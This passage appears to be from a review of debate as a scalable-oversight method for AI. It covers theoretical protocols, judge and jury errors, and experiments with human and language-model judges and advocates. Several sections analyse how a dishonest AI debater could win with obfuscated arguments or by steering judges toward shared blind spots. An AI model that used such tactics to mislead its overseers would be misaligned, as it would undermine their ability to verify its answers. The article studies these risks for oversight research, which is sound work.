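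The judge now needs a rule for when the opponent insists that a long argument has a flaw but cannot point to it. Accepting such arguments lets Alice win with a false one, but rejecting them lets a dishonest Bob defeat any long, correct argument by saying that it must be wrong somewhere. Spot checks hardly help, because a judge who checks 1,000 random steps out of a million will miss a single faulty step 99.9 per cent of the time.

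Barnes and Christiano do not think the factoring argument itself would fool a judge, since Bob could explain why such claims are hard to refute. They worried more about the physics arguments and believed they could build an obfuscated one for every question they were studying. Their method is to pick a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argue for it, and repeat. After enough repetitions, the dishonest debater either is defending something true or has collected false claims to build on. Honest arguments looked no tidier, and two that they had mapped less than halfway already had about 30 steps each.

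They concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, the judge can trust little beyond conclusions that the debater could prove in full in writing. The corresponding complexity class is MA, in which the judge uses random choices to check a written proof of polynomial length. Most theorists believe MA is far smaller than PSPACE.

### Writing out every step

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) accept roughly this limit and ask how little human judgment is then enough. They model human judgment as an *oracle*, a black box that returns a person's answer to any short yes-or-no question. The debaters predict those answers from what they have learned in training, so only the judge's questions take up a real person's time.

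In the simplest version, Alice carries out the whole chain of reasoning, which has *T* steps, and writes down the result of each one. Bob reads it and names one step he says is wrong. The judge checks only that step. If Alice has been honest, any step Bob names will pass. If she has not, at least one step doesn't follow from the earlier ones, and Bob can find it by checking every step, which takes him about as long as the reasoning did. Alice's trick with the factors fails here because she would have to write out a division for every number in the range.

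The table shows how each participant's work grows, ignoring constant factors. *S* is the memory the reasoning needs and *l* is the length of a question to the human. In *cross-examination*, the participants can question separate copies of a debater, and the copies cannot see one another's answers, so a lying debater has trouble keeping its story consistent.

| Setting | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Questions to humans |
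|---|---|---|---|
| No cross-examination | *T* log *T* | *S* log *T* | Constant |
| With cross-examination | *T* log *T* | *l* log *T* | Constant |
| Human answers vary | *K*²*T* log *T* | *K*² + *l* log *T* | *K*² |

"Doubly efficient" refers to the limits on both the debaters and the judge. The honest side wins within these limits even if its opponent has unlimited computing time. When human answers vary, the honest side wins at least three times in five, and repeating the debate improves its chances.

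*K* measures how sensitive the conclusion is to small errors about what people think. If every probability in the reasoning shifts by one percentage point, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most *K* points. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice reviews research on caffeine and learning, leaves out a study, and says that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters. In a long argument, many small misstatements of such shares can add up. At worst, *K* is as large as *T*, in which case the method saves nothing.

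The number of questions can be constant and still be large. With *K* = 1, the published protocol has the judge collect about 20 million human answers on the single disputed step. A tighter proof would presumably reduce this number greatly, but the theorem only describes how the number grows and does not show that collecting the answers is practical.

The method's main drawback is that someone must write out the full argument in steps that a person could check. For a contract, this would mean justifying every clause. An expert's confidence often comes from long experience, and Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90 per cent sure of far more than they could prove to a layperson in a reasonable time.

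### Betting on the subclaims

The next proposal, from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), is meant to avoid writing everything out, and gives the debaters different jobs. Alice, the *prover*, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the *estimator*, only has to say how probable each subclaim is, not find the flaw. Alice then chooses one subclaim, says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits that subclaim in turn. At the last level, the judge decides whether the chosen subclaim is true.

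Alice's payoff at that level is *a*(*v* − *p*), and Bob loses whatever she gains. Here *p* is Bob's probability, *v* is 1 if the judge finds the subclaim true and 0 if not, and *a* is 1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right".

Suppose Alice presents an obfuscated argument with ten subclaims, of which exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob says so and gives each subclaim a 90 per cent chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says "too low", she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so her average gain is zero. It is also zero if she says "too high". Bob can therefore admit that he cannot find the flaw without losing points on average.

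At the earlier levels, the protocol tests whether Bob is consistent. It draws true and false answers from the probabilities he has just stated, works out what they imply for the claim above, and compares the result with the probability he gave that claim earlier. In the example, every draw contains one false subclaim, so the claim above always fails, as Bob had said. Alice also receives an initial reward if her answer to the main question matches a random draw from Bob's first estimate.

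But Bob could abuse the same trick. Suppose Alice is honest and all ten subclaims are true, but Bob says that one of them is false and gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. He is completely wrong about the main claim but only ten percentage points off on each subclaim, so Alice can gain only 0.1 by exposing him. If he does this at three levels in a row, her gain falls to 0.001.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require *stability*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims, ρ is 10. But if the conclusion is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be overturned to change it, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. Arguments that rest on a lot of overlapping evidence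 tend to be stable, while mathematical proofs, which a single wrong step can invalidate, tend not to be. The rewards grow by a factor of ρ at each level, so that when Bob is caught, Alice gains more than she lost before then.

The main theorem shows that if an argument with *d* levels of subclaims is stable and Alice can answer every subclaim, honesty earns her at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average, whatever Bob does. For any strategy Alice uses, Bob also has one that limits her average to at most *c*/ρ^(*d*+1) + η, where *c* is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is a margin that Bob can shrink by using more computation. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, an honest Alice earns at least 1/256 on average, while Bob can limit an Alice who is right 70 per cent of the time to at most 0.7/256 plus the margin. Brown-Cohen and colleagues deduce that if Alice commits to a strategy before Bob responds,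 she answers almost all questions correctly in every approximate equilibrium, provided that nearly all of them have stable arguments that she can defend.

Bob needs at most *q*2^(3*q*)*nd*²/η² operations, up to a constant factor, where *n* is the length of the question and each operation may consult Alice's strategy. The part that depends on *q* is 128 for two subclaims and more than 10 billion for ten. This growth is a problem because the protocol saves the most work when ρ is much smaller than *q*, which requires splits with many subclaims.

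The proof also does not give a Bob that could be used in practice, because the procedure that builds him needs the true answers at every step. It shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but one would still have to be found by training. An earlier preprint defined stability in a way that made the main result wrong, and the corrected version of July 2026 credits three additional authors with finding and fixing the error.

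The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, and suggest leaving mathematical subclaims to software that checks formal proofs. They also stress that the guarantee holds only on average over many questions. That is enough for a training reward, which only has to favour honest answers over time. But a court or sales platform has to decide individual cases, and the theorem does not guarantee that the debater with the higher reward in any single debate is right.

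### How much the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measure only the judge's work, not the debaters'. They define the *Debate Query Complexity* of a yes-or-no problem as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, in the input and debate transcript combined, to reach the right answer whenever the honest debater plays well.

The basic method treats a computation as a network of *s* gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob writes down the position of one he says is wrong. The judge reads that position, which takes log₂ *s* bits, and then the gate's two inputs and claimed output, which are one bit each. The total is log₂ *s* + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a million gates and 43 for a trillion.

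No protocol can do much better. If the answer can depend on any of the *n* bits of the input, the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits from the input and transcript combined, which is about 20 for a million-bit input. Letting the judge choose at random where to look saves at most about three bits. The main theorem is that the problems a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to log *n* are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, a slightly enlarged version of PSPACE, so a judge who reads very little loses none of debate's theoretical power. By the formula of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 20 queries is near the minimum for a million-bit input, and harder problems can need several times as many, though still very few. They nonetheless say that about 20 are enough however complex the problem is.

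These figures are not estimates of a human judge's workload, because checking one gate is trivial compared with deciding whether a study has a clear flaw. Alice's transcript also has to list every gate, and the debaters are again all-powerful, so obfuscated arguments cannot arise. The paper's open problems include whether the result holds with limited debaters and real human judgments.

Two other papers count the questions put to the human oracle. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) looks for protocols that solve broad classes of problems with few such questions. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols with a single prover and no opponent. This is a change of direction from the 2023 work, which justified competition partly on the grounds that the best-known theorems about checking a single prover fail once the computation can consult a black box such as human judgment.

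### When the judge is wrong

In all these protocols, the judge must get the last step right. Suppose the judge in the ledger example always misreads partial refunds as full ones. Alice puts her extra £20 into a partial refund, Bob leads the judge to it, and the judge rules for Alice. Alice can exploit this error even if such entries are rare, because she chooses where to lie. Random mistakes are much less dangerous, because Alice cannot plan around them and repeating the debate averages them out. The 2023 theorems allow for human answers that vary at random, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens when the judge is consistently wrong about some questions.

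The theorems in the 2023 and 2025 work define the right answer as the one that human judgment would support if someone applied it to every step. If people share a mistaken belief that affects the conclusion, the theorems still hold, but the winning strategy is to argue for the mistaken answer.

Experiments suggest that consistent errors are common. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examined 12 failed debates on logic puzzles and traced 11 to the judge's own faulty logic, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that in 14 of the 20 combinations it reviewed, at least 70 per cent of the judge's errors came from endorsing wrong answers. The design used in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) could isolate such errors because it fixes the facts and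 conclusion of each turn in advance and varies only the style of reasoning between them.

Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges might do better than a single judge. Voudouris and co-authors studied the problem in a 2026 theoretical paper. According to Carro and colleagues' summary of that paper, systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, and diverse juries may reduce the risk.

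The simple calculations in the table show how much a jury's accuracy depends on the diversity of its jurors. The first row gives the chance that a majority is right if each juror is right 80 per cent of the time and the jurors err independently. In the second row, each juror is still right 80 per cent of the time, but all share a blind spot covering 10 per cent of questions. The third row is for a single claim about which 60 per cent of potential jurors hold a false belief that the debate does not change.

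| | One juror | Three jurors | Nine jurors | Very large jury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 80% | 89.6% | 98.0% | 100% |
| Shared blind spot | 80% | 86.9% | 89.9% | 90% |
| Common false belief | 40% | 35.2% | 26.7% | 0% |

Adding jurors averages out their independent errors but not the errors they share. If most people would misjudge a claim, a larger jury is more likely to reach the wrong verdict.

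The second row is still too optimistic about a debate because it assumes that questions fall into the blind spot by chance, when a dishonest debater will try to steer them there. If the debater succeeds in half of all disputes, even a very large jury is right only half the time. The jury's reliability therefore depends on whether a dishonest debater can steer the debate towards any claim that would fool most of the jury. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris and co-authors also consider this worst case crucial.

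The argument for juries holds if the jurors are wrong about different claims. Suppose three jurors each have one blind spot and are otherwise reliable. If no two blind spots overlap, each claim fools at most one juror, so the majority is right wherever Alice leads the debate. But if two jurors share a blind spot, Alice wins every time she reaches it, and adding jurors with the same weakness only increases her majority. Requiring unanimity would help, because a single juror who saw the flaw could block her. However, three independent jurors who are each right 80 per cent of the time would fail to agree in 48 per cent of cases, and the procedure would need another way to decide those.

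AI jurors may well fall short of this condition, since separately developed models can make the same mistakes. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small language models as judges, the best three-model jury beat the best single model by only 0.06 percentage points, because the strongest models shared most of their errors. Carro and colleagues found that when a majority of jurors built from the same model started with the same false belief, voting preserved the error and larger panels did not help. Choosing jurors whose mistakes do not overlap might achieve more, but *SLMJury* points out that this requires knowing which cases each model will get wrong, which nobody knows when the system is in use.

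## Do judges decide more accurately after hearing two AI advocates?

Researchers test whether debate works with imperfect judges by giving a human or AI judge a question with a known answer, having two advocates argue over it, and counting how often the judge picks the right side. They compare this accuracy with that of a judge who works alone or hears only one advocate. The results conflict, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the judges knew before the debate.

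### Giving the judge facts it lacks

Parrish and co-authors reported in two 2022 papers that debates of one and two turns did not help people answer hard questions about long reading passages. Michael and co-authors (2023) found that judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Khan and co-authors (2024) found in the same setting that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges. But on tasks without a hidden text, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton and co-authors, 2024) found that judges were not consistently more accurate with debate than when they answered alone.

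Before hearing the advocates, a judge who cannot see the text has about a 50 per cent chance of choosing correctly between two answers, and one well-chosen quotation can settle the question. If software checks the quotations, they are also verifiable evidence in the economists' sense.

The same quality of advocacy improves accuracy less when the judge can read the text, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a judge who cannot read the text must choose between two answers, and the honest debater quotes the decisive line in 60 per cent of debates. If the judge guesses in the rest, it is right 80 per cent of the time, 30 points better than by guessing alone. Now suppose the judge can read the text and finds the line unaided 60 per cent of the time. It is then right 80 per cent of the time without a debate. If the debater quotes the line in 60 per cent of the cases where the judge missed it,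 accuracy rises to 92 per cent, a gain of 12 points.

Hiding the text from the judge also puts consultancy at a disadvantage, because a consultant assigned the wrong answer has an incentive not to quote the line that refutes it.

### People who start out wrong

Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic passenger aircraft and mirror-image molecules, and wrote ten pairs of competing statements on each. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that the government paid for exploratory research and gave up. Anyone who thinks that nobody ever built a working supersonic aircraft will find the false statement more plausible. The debaters had no hidden text to draw on, and no domain experts checked the statements.

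The 507 human judges first said what they believed about the general topic, and the team kept roughly equal numbers of judges with true and false beliefs. Each judge then chose between two specific statements, read the arguments and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued the opposing sides in three turns of up to 100 words each, without knowing what the judge believed. In the consultancy version, one copy argued for an assigned statement and answered the judge's questions.

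The table gives judges' accuracy before and after the arguments. The last column shows whether the change is statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce a change that large.

| What the judges did | Judges | Before | After | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| Read a debate, later to discuss it with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | No |
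| Read a debate, later to discuss it with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | No |
| Read a debate, then judged a related claim | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | No |
| Questioned one consultant | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |

The main result is in the first row. Of those 92 judges, 19 switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 switched from right to wrong. In consultancy, 16 judges switched from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong.

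The comparison is weaker evidence than it appears. The debate group happened to start ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. Their final scores differ by nine points, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in four in groups of this size. These 92 judges gave 53 right answers, and random guessing would do at least that well about 9 per cent of the time.

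The judges in the next two rows also read a debate and answered alone before any discussion, so they can be pooled with those in the main result. Across all 324 judges, accuracy rose from 48.5 to 58.6 per cent. Debate corrected 58 of them and misled 25, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The pooled result is firmer evidence than the main result, but it shows a smaller effect, about ten points instead of sixteen.

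Debate helped most when the judge's general belief was false. In the first group, judges with a false belief went from 9 to 20 right answers out of 45, and those with a true belief went from 29 to 33 out of 47. Neither change is significant on its own, and the judges with a false belief still gave more wrong answers than right ones.

Consultancy, in which a judge hears from only one AI advocate, made judges more confident but not more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 for judges who read a debate. A platform employee who reads only the buyer's file may therefore become more confident in the decision without being more likely to be right.

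The fourth row reports a test of whether a correction from one debate helps judges assess a different claim. A judge learned from the debate about the flight ban that supersonic airliners had existed, and then had to decide whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Judges were about as accurate as those asked about the debated claim itself, but their accuracy did not differ significantly from guessing.

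These judges had little invested in their beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and co-authors used claims about COVID-19 and climate change, and grouped judges by whether their views were mainstream or sceptical. Debate again outperformed consultancy, but Carro and colleagues report that these human judges gained less than those in their own experiment. One possible reason is that 600 words of debate are less likely to persuade people who have argued about vaccines for years. Another is that Rahman and co-authors' judges were more accurate to begin with. The comparison does not show which reason matters more.

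### Models as judges

Carro and colleagues had eight language models judge the same debates, most of them much weaker models than the leading systems of 2026. The middle column shows accuracy before and after debate when the models received no instructions about what to believe, and an asterisk marks a significant change. For the last column, the prompt told each model to judge from the perspective of someone with the false general belief.

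| Judge | No belief supplied | False belief supplied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4%* | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 3.5% → 20.2% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% → 62.8% | 25.2% → 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% → 58.6% | 44.7% → 13.5% |
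| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% → 47.5%* | 11.3% → 17.5% |

Most of these models were probably trained on the relevant facts, so they started far ahead of the human judges and had less room to improve. Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly without a supplied belief. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell after debate, though not significantly, and fell significantly after consultancy, from 84.4 to 76.6 per cent.

The last column shows that the same transcripts could correct one judge and entrench another. Gemini 2.5 Pro abandoned some of the errors it had been given, while GPT-5.2 and Qwen2.5-7B gave up most of their right answers. Because a debate contains arguments for both sides, a judge playing a sceptic can accept the ones that support the sceptic's position.

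However, a belief supplied in a prompt does not closely imitate a human one. The prompt instructed the model to answer from the assigned perspective but to change its mind if the debate gave strong reasons to, so a model that never changed its mind may have been following the first instruction. In Rahman and co-authors' study, models with supplied personas outperformed both people and models without personas, while in the newer experiment, models with supplied beliefs ended close to human accuracy.

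### When a critic helps

The judges in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* could see everything relevant. A proposer model solved each problem, a critic model said whether it agreed with the solution, and a weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles. Each puzzle required the solver to work out a rule from example grids and apply it to a new one. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer argued for its own solution without a critic.

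The experiment scores judges by macro-F1, the average of one score for identifying correct solutions and another for identifying wrong ones, because accuracy can be high even for a judge who accepts everything. If 70 per cent of solutions are correct, such a judge is right 70 per cent of the time but has a macro-F1 of about 41 out of 100.

The table compares consultancy with debate. The error columns give percentages of all problems, and the last column shows how often the critic objected to a correct solution.

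| Proposer and critic / judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct solutions rejected | False objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 16.0 → 8.7 | 3.5 → 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 18.3 → 8.3 | 0.8 → 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 27.7 → 18.5 | 2.5 → 0.8 | 1.7 |
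| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 13.5 → 13.5 | 4.6 → 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 13.3 → 14.9 | 10.3 → 7.5 | 10.7 |

The first three gains are significant and the last two changes are not. Debate helped mainly by reducing false acceptances. This matters for training because a false acceptance rewards a model for a wrong answer, while a false rejection only withholds a deserved reward.

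In all five pairings the proposer solved more problems than the judge, so a general gap in ability does not explain why only three improved. Those three differed from the other two in that the critic could tell correct solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could from the solution alone. In the gpt-oss pairing the critic was slightly worse at this than the judge, and in the last pairing it was better by only 0.7 points.

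The judge also had to check what the critic said. One programming task was to build a tree of *n* nodes whose subtree sizes added up to a given total. The proposer's program rejected only totals below *n*, and a judge working without a critic ran the supplied examples and approved it. When a critic took part, it pointed out that the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1, which is 5 for three nodes. The judge then constructed a case that neither debater had tried and found that the program failed.

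A gpt-oss judge received an equally useful objection that a program failed when the input was zero. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special rule for zero, and approved the solution with 99 per cent confidence.

Claude Opus's reviews of the transcripts suggest that this was a pattern. The judges in the three successful pairings did their own checking in 78 to 100 per cent of the correct verdicts reviewed. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67 to 82 per cent without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one. Nobody checked a sample of the reviews by hand, so the large drop is more reliable than the exact rates. The experiment cannot show which condition matters more, because it had only five pairings and both conditions failed in the same two.

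Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first objection. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw the later rebuttals agreed with judges who did not in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. A second consultant, tested on two of the programming pairings, did not improve the judge's accuracy in one and reduced it in the other. The theoretical protocols need many rounds to find one false step in a very long argument, whereas these solutions were probably short enough for a single objection to find the error.

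These critics also differed from a party's advocate in that they could agree. When the Qwen3.5-122B critic objected, it was right about 85 per cent of the time, so its objection was informative even before the judge read the reasons. The weakest critic was right in only about two thirds of its objections. The seller's AI in the vase dispute will object to every claim its client wants to resist, so the judge learns nothing from the objection itself and must rely entirely on what the AI says.

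### Adding more judges

When three judges are each right 70 per cent of the time, their majority vote is right 78.4 per cent of the time if their errors are independent, but only 70 per cent if they all make the same errors.

Voting also exaggerates changes in judges' accuracy. If debate raises the accuracy of independent judges from 45 to 60 per cent, the accuracy of three-judge panels rises from 42.5 to 64.8 per cent, because majority voting lowers accuracy when each judge is right less than half the time and raises it when each is right more than half the time. The panels therefore gain 22 points compared with 15 for individual judges, although voting adds less than 5 points to the final accuracy.

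After their experiment, Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate. The accuracy of a simple majority vote rose from 43.1 per cent before the debate to 62.5 per cent after it. When each vote was weighted by the judge's stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, the best result for human judges. Both gains are significant. But individual judges in the experiments from which the groups were drawn were right 58.6 per cent of the time after debate, and a majority of three independent judges at that level would be right 62.8 per cent of the time. Most of the improvement therefore came from the debate, and voting added about as much as would be expected if the judges were independent. Weighting by confidence raised the number of correct groups after the debate from 45 to 47.

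Discussing the debate did not significantly change the human judges' accuracy. It went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent among people who talked in groups of two to four for three to ten minutes, and from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent among people who talked with two AI models. Confidence rose by about five points in both cases.

In the model panels, Carro and colleagues gave some judges true beliefs and others false ones. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answer during discussion 25.1 per cent of the time, significantly more often than judges in the majority (8.2 per cent). The table shows how often minority judges switched in each direction.

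| Panel | Gave up the right answer | Gave up the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges from a mix of models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges from a mix of models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In panels built from one model, correct minorities gave way more often than mistaken ones, but the difference is not statistically significant after correction. In mixed panels, mistaken minorities gave way more often, a reversal that is significant only with seven judges. Discussion also produced a statistically significant rise in the accuracy of the mixed seven-judge panels, from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. These judges differed in both underlying model and assigned demographic persona, so either could explain the improvement.

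Requiring three copies of one model to agree significantly lowered accuracy, from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. The analysis gave a wrong score to the 4.1 per cent of panels that failed to agree, so deadlock rather than bad persuasion may explain much of the loss.

*SLMJury* tested panels on a simpler task. Its 16 small models were given a question, a student's solution and the reference answer, and judged whether the solution was correct. The best single judge was right 89.55 per cent of the time. Three independent judges of that quality would reach about 97 per cent, but the best real panel gained only 0.06 points. In a separate test, three agents gave verdicts, then criticised and revised them for up to five rounds. This lowered accuracy in every configuration tested.

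The procedure that *SLMJury* calls a debate was a cooperative discussion among agents who had the answer key. The result gives reason to doubt that more discussion among similar judges will help, but it provides little evidence about whether two opposed advocates can inform a judge who lacks the answer.

### Why the results disagree

A judge can lack information that the advocates have even when no text is hidden. The people in the experiment by Carro and colleagues lacked facts that Claude Opus 4.5 had presumably learned in training, so each side could tell them something new. Large models had probably learned those facts too. The human gains therefore look more like those in the early hidden-text experiments than one would expect from a study with no hidden document.

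*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* directly tests how the gap in ability between advocate and judge affects debate's advantage over consultancy. The larger Qwen3.5-122B judged the same programming transcripts as Qwen3.5-35B. Its macro-F1 score after consultancy was 80.5, compared with 69.2 for the smaller model, and its score after debate was 83.7, compared with 83.3. Debate's advantage shrank from 14 points to about 3 because the larger model could find for itself most of what the critic had supplied to the smaller one. When the larger model was also given simpler instructions, the remaining advantage of 1.9 points was not significant.

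Kenton and co-authors found that debate could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters, as well as when it was the same model. Carro and colleagues tentatively explain their own results in a similar way, suggesting that Claude Sonnet 4 was perhaps too close to the debaters in ability and the small open models too far behind. Human judges don't fit this explanation well, because the gap between them and the debaters was presumably the widest and their accuracy still improved.

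The effect of debate on a group's accuracy depends partly on how many judges are right beforehand. Across the three human groups that read a debate and answered alone, 35 per cent of the judges who were initially wrong switched to the right answer, and 16 per cent of those who were initially right switched to the wrong one. At those rates, a group that began with 41 per cent accuracy would improve, while one that began with 90 per cent would fall to 79. The break-even point is about 69 per cent. Well-informed judges should be harder to mislead, so these rates will not apply to them exactly, but they show how the same debate can help one group and harm another. GPT-5.2 improved from a high starting point because it gave up only about 1 per cent of its right answers.

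Whether the judge is human also matters, though no experiment isolates its effect. The judgments of the small open models depended heavily on the order of the arguments. Llama-3.1-8B, with no supplied belief, was right 83.3 per cent of the time when the correct side came first and 42.4 per cent when it came second. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect, so not all AI judges have this weakness. Kenton and co-authors suggest another possible difference from human judges, which is that models trained to answer questions directly may have had little practice at judging debates.

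People who read a debate were right in 61.3 per cent of their verdicts, and in 74.0 per cent of those they held with at least 75 per cent confidence. Claude Sonnet 4 judges given a false belief, by contrast, were typically more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. A platform could send its staff's least confident decisions for a second look, but applying the same rule to such a model would miss many of its mistakes.

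*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* recommends testing a critic and judge on a small set of cases with known answers before relying on them. Programming contests provide hundreds of such cases, but a sales platform would first have to find refund disputes in which someone had established what the package contained.

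## How far can a skilled advocate move a judge regardless of the merits?

A debate can make judges more accurate on average and still give an advantage to whichever side has the better advocate. Researchers measure this advantage by keeping the dispute the same and changing only who argues each side, or how they argue. Suttle and Lillis did this with AI judges and legal cases, while *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* used human judges and detective stories.

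### Changing the advocate

Suttle and Lillis chose 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Competent lawyers had disagreed about the answer in these cases, so argument could reasonably make a difference. Four language models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) acted as advocates and wrote statements of up to 300 words for each side of each case. They were told to argue as strongly as possible while staying honest and faithful to the facts.

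Each test used a randomly chosen case and one statement for each side, from two different advocates. The judges were 20 configurations of AI models, some of which were the same model with different amounts of reasoning allowed. They read the facts, the legal question and both statements, then named a winner. Neither advocate could reply to the other. Because the sides were assigned at random, no advocate had systematically better cases. If the choice of advocate made no difference, each would win about half the time.

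A judge's persuadability is |*m*₁ − *m*₂|/2*n*, where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the numbers of tests that two advocates win out of *n* against each other. If one wins 75 of 100 tests and the other wins 25, the score is 50/200, or 0.25. The score is the distance between an advocate's win rate, here 75 per cent, and an even split, so it runs from 0 to 0.5.

Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the judges' scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, which means the more successful advocate in a pair typically won 58 to 70 per cent of the time. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, it won 63 to just over 90 per cent of the time, depending on the judge.

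The table shows eight of the 20 configurations. The last two columns come from follow-up tests, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro because Gemini 3 Pro was no longer available.

| Judge | Average score | Strongest advocate's win rate | Verdict changed when order reversed | Verdict changed by one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro / 3.1 Pro, more reasoning | 0.110 | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 0.108 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
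| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 0.103 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with reasoning | 0.170 | 82% | 22% | 44% |
| Deepseek-chat | 0.185 | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 0.195 | 82% | 26% | 93% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.117 | 72% | 35% | 75% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 0.089 | 63% | 58% | 82% |

The formula counts any lead as persuasion, even one due to luck. With about 100 tests for each pair of advocates, a judge that decided by coin toss would score about 0.04 on average, so a score of 0.08 is weaker evidence of persuasion than it looks. The effect was still statistically significant for every judge.

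These figures also apply only to hard cases. Suppose one dispute in five is as finely balanced as these appeals, and the advocate makes no difference in the rest. An advocate who wins 90 per cent of the balanced disputes, instead of half, then raises their overall win rate by 8 percentage points. That is still a large advantage for a company that has thousands of disputes a year with customers who use weaker systems.

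### Independent judgement or inability to compare

A judge can score low because it judges independently, or because it is too weak to compare the arguments and gives near-random verdicts. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning had one of the lowest scores, so on that measure alone it looks at least as independent as the much larger models.

Suttle and Lillis repeated the tests between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the parties and their statements in reverse order. The verdict changed in 11 to 58 per cent of trials, depending on the judge. A judge that tossed a coin would change its verdict half the time, so GPT-5 nano's 58 per cent is about what one would expect from random decisions. It had no consistent preference for either position, since it chose the first party in 51 per cent of trials. Mistral Small, by contrast, chose the second party in 65 per cent. In the published table, seven of the 20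 configurations significantly favour one position, two of them the first and five the second. (The text of the paper counts an eighth, a Gemini model, but its figure in the table is not significant.)

Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so some verdicts would change even if the arguments stayed in the same order. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 decided the cases without any arguments, it gave its usual answer in 97 per cent of runs. Two runs would therefore disagree at most 6 per cent of the time, but reversing the order of the arguments changed 18 per cent of its verdicts. With less reasoning allowed, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer in 89 per cent of runs, so two runs would disagree between 11 and 20 per cent of the time. Reversing the order changed 11 per cent of its verdicts, so order may have had little effect. Running the same prompt twice, with the arguments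 in the same order, would have been a better control.

The one-sided trials show more clearly why a judge has a low score. Each judge first decided the case without arguments, then reread the facts with GPT-5.1's argument for the opposite result. Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly kept its original verdict, changing it in 7 per cent of trials. GPT-5 nano changed its verdict in 82 per cent. It accepted almost any argument, so two opposing arguments largely cancelled each other out.

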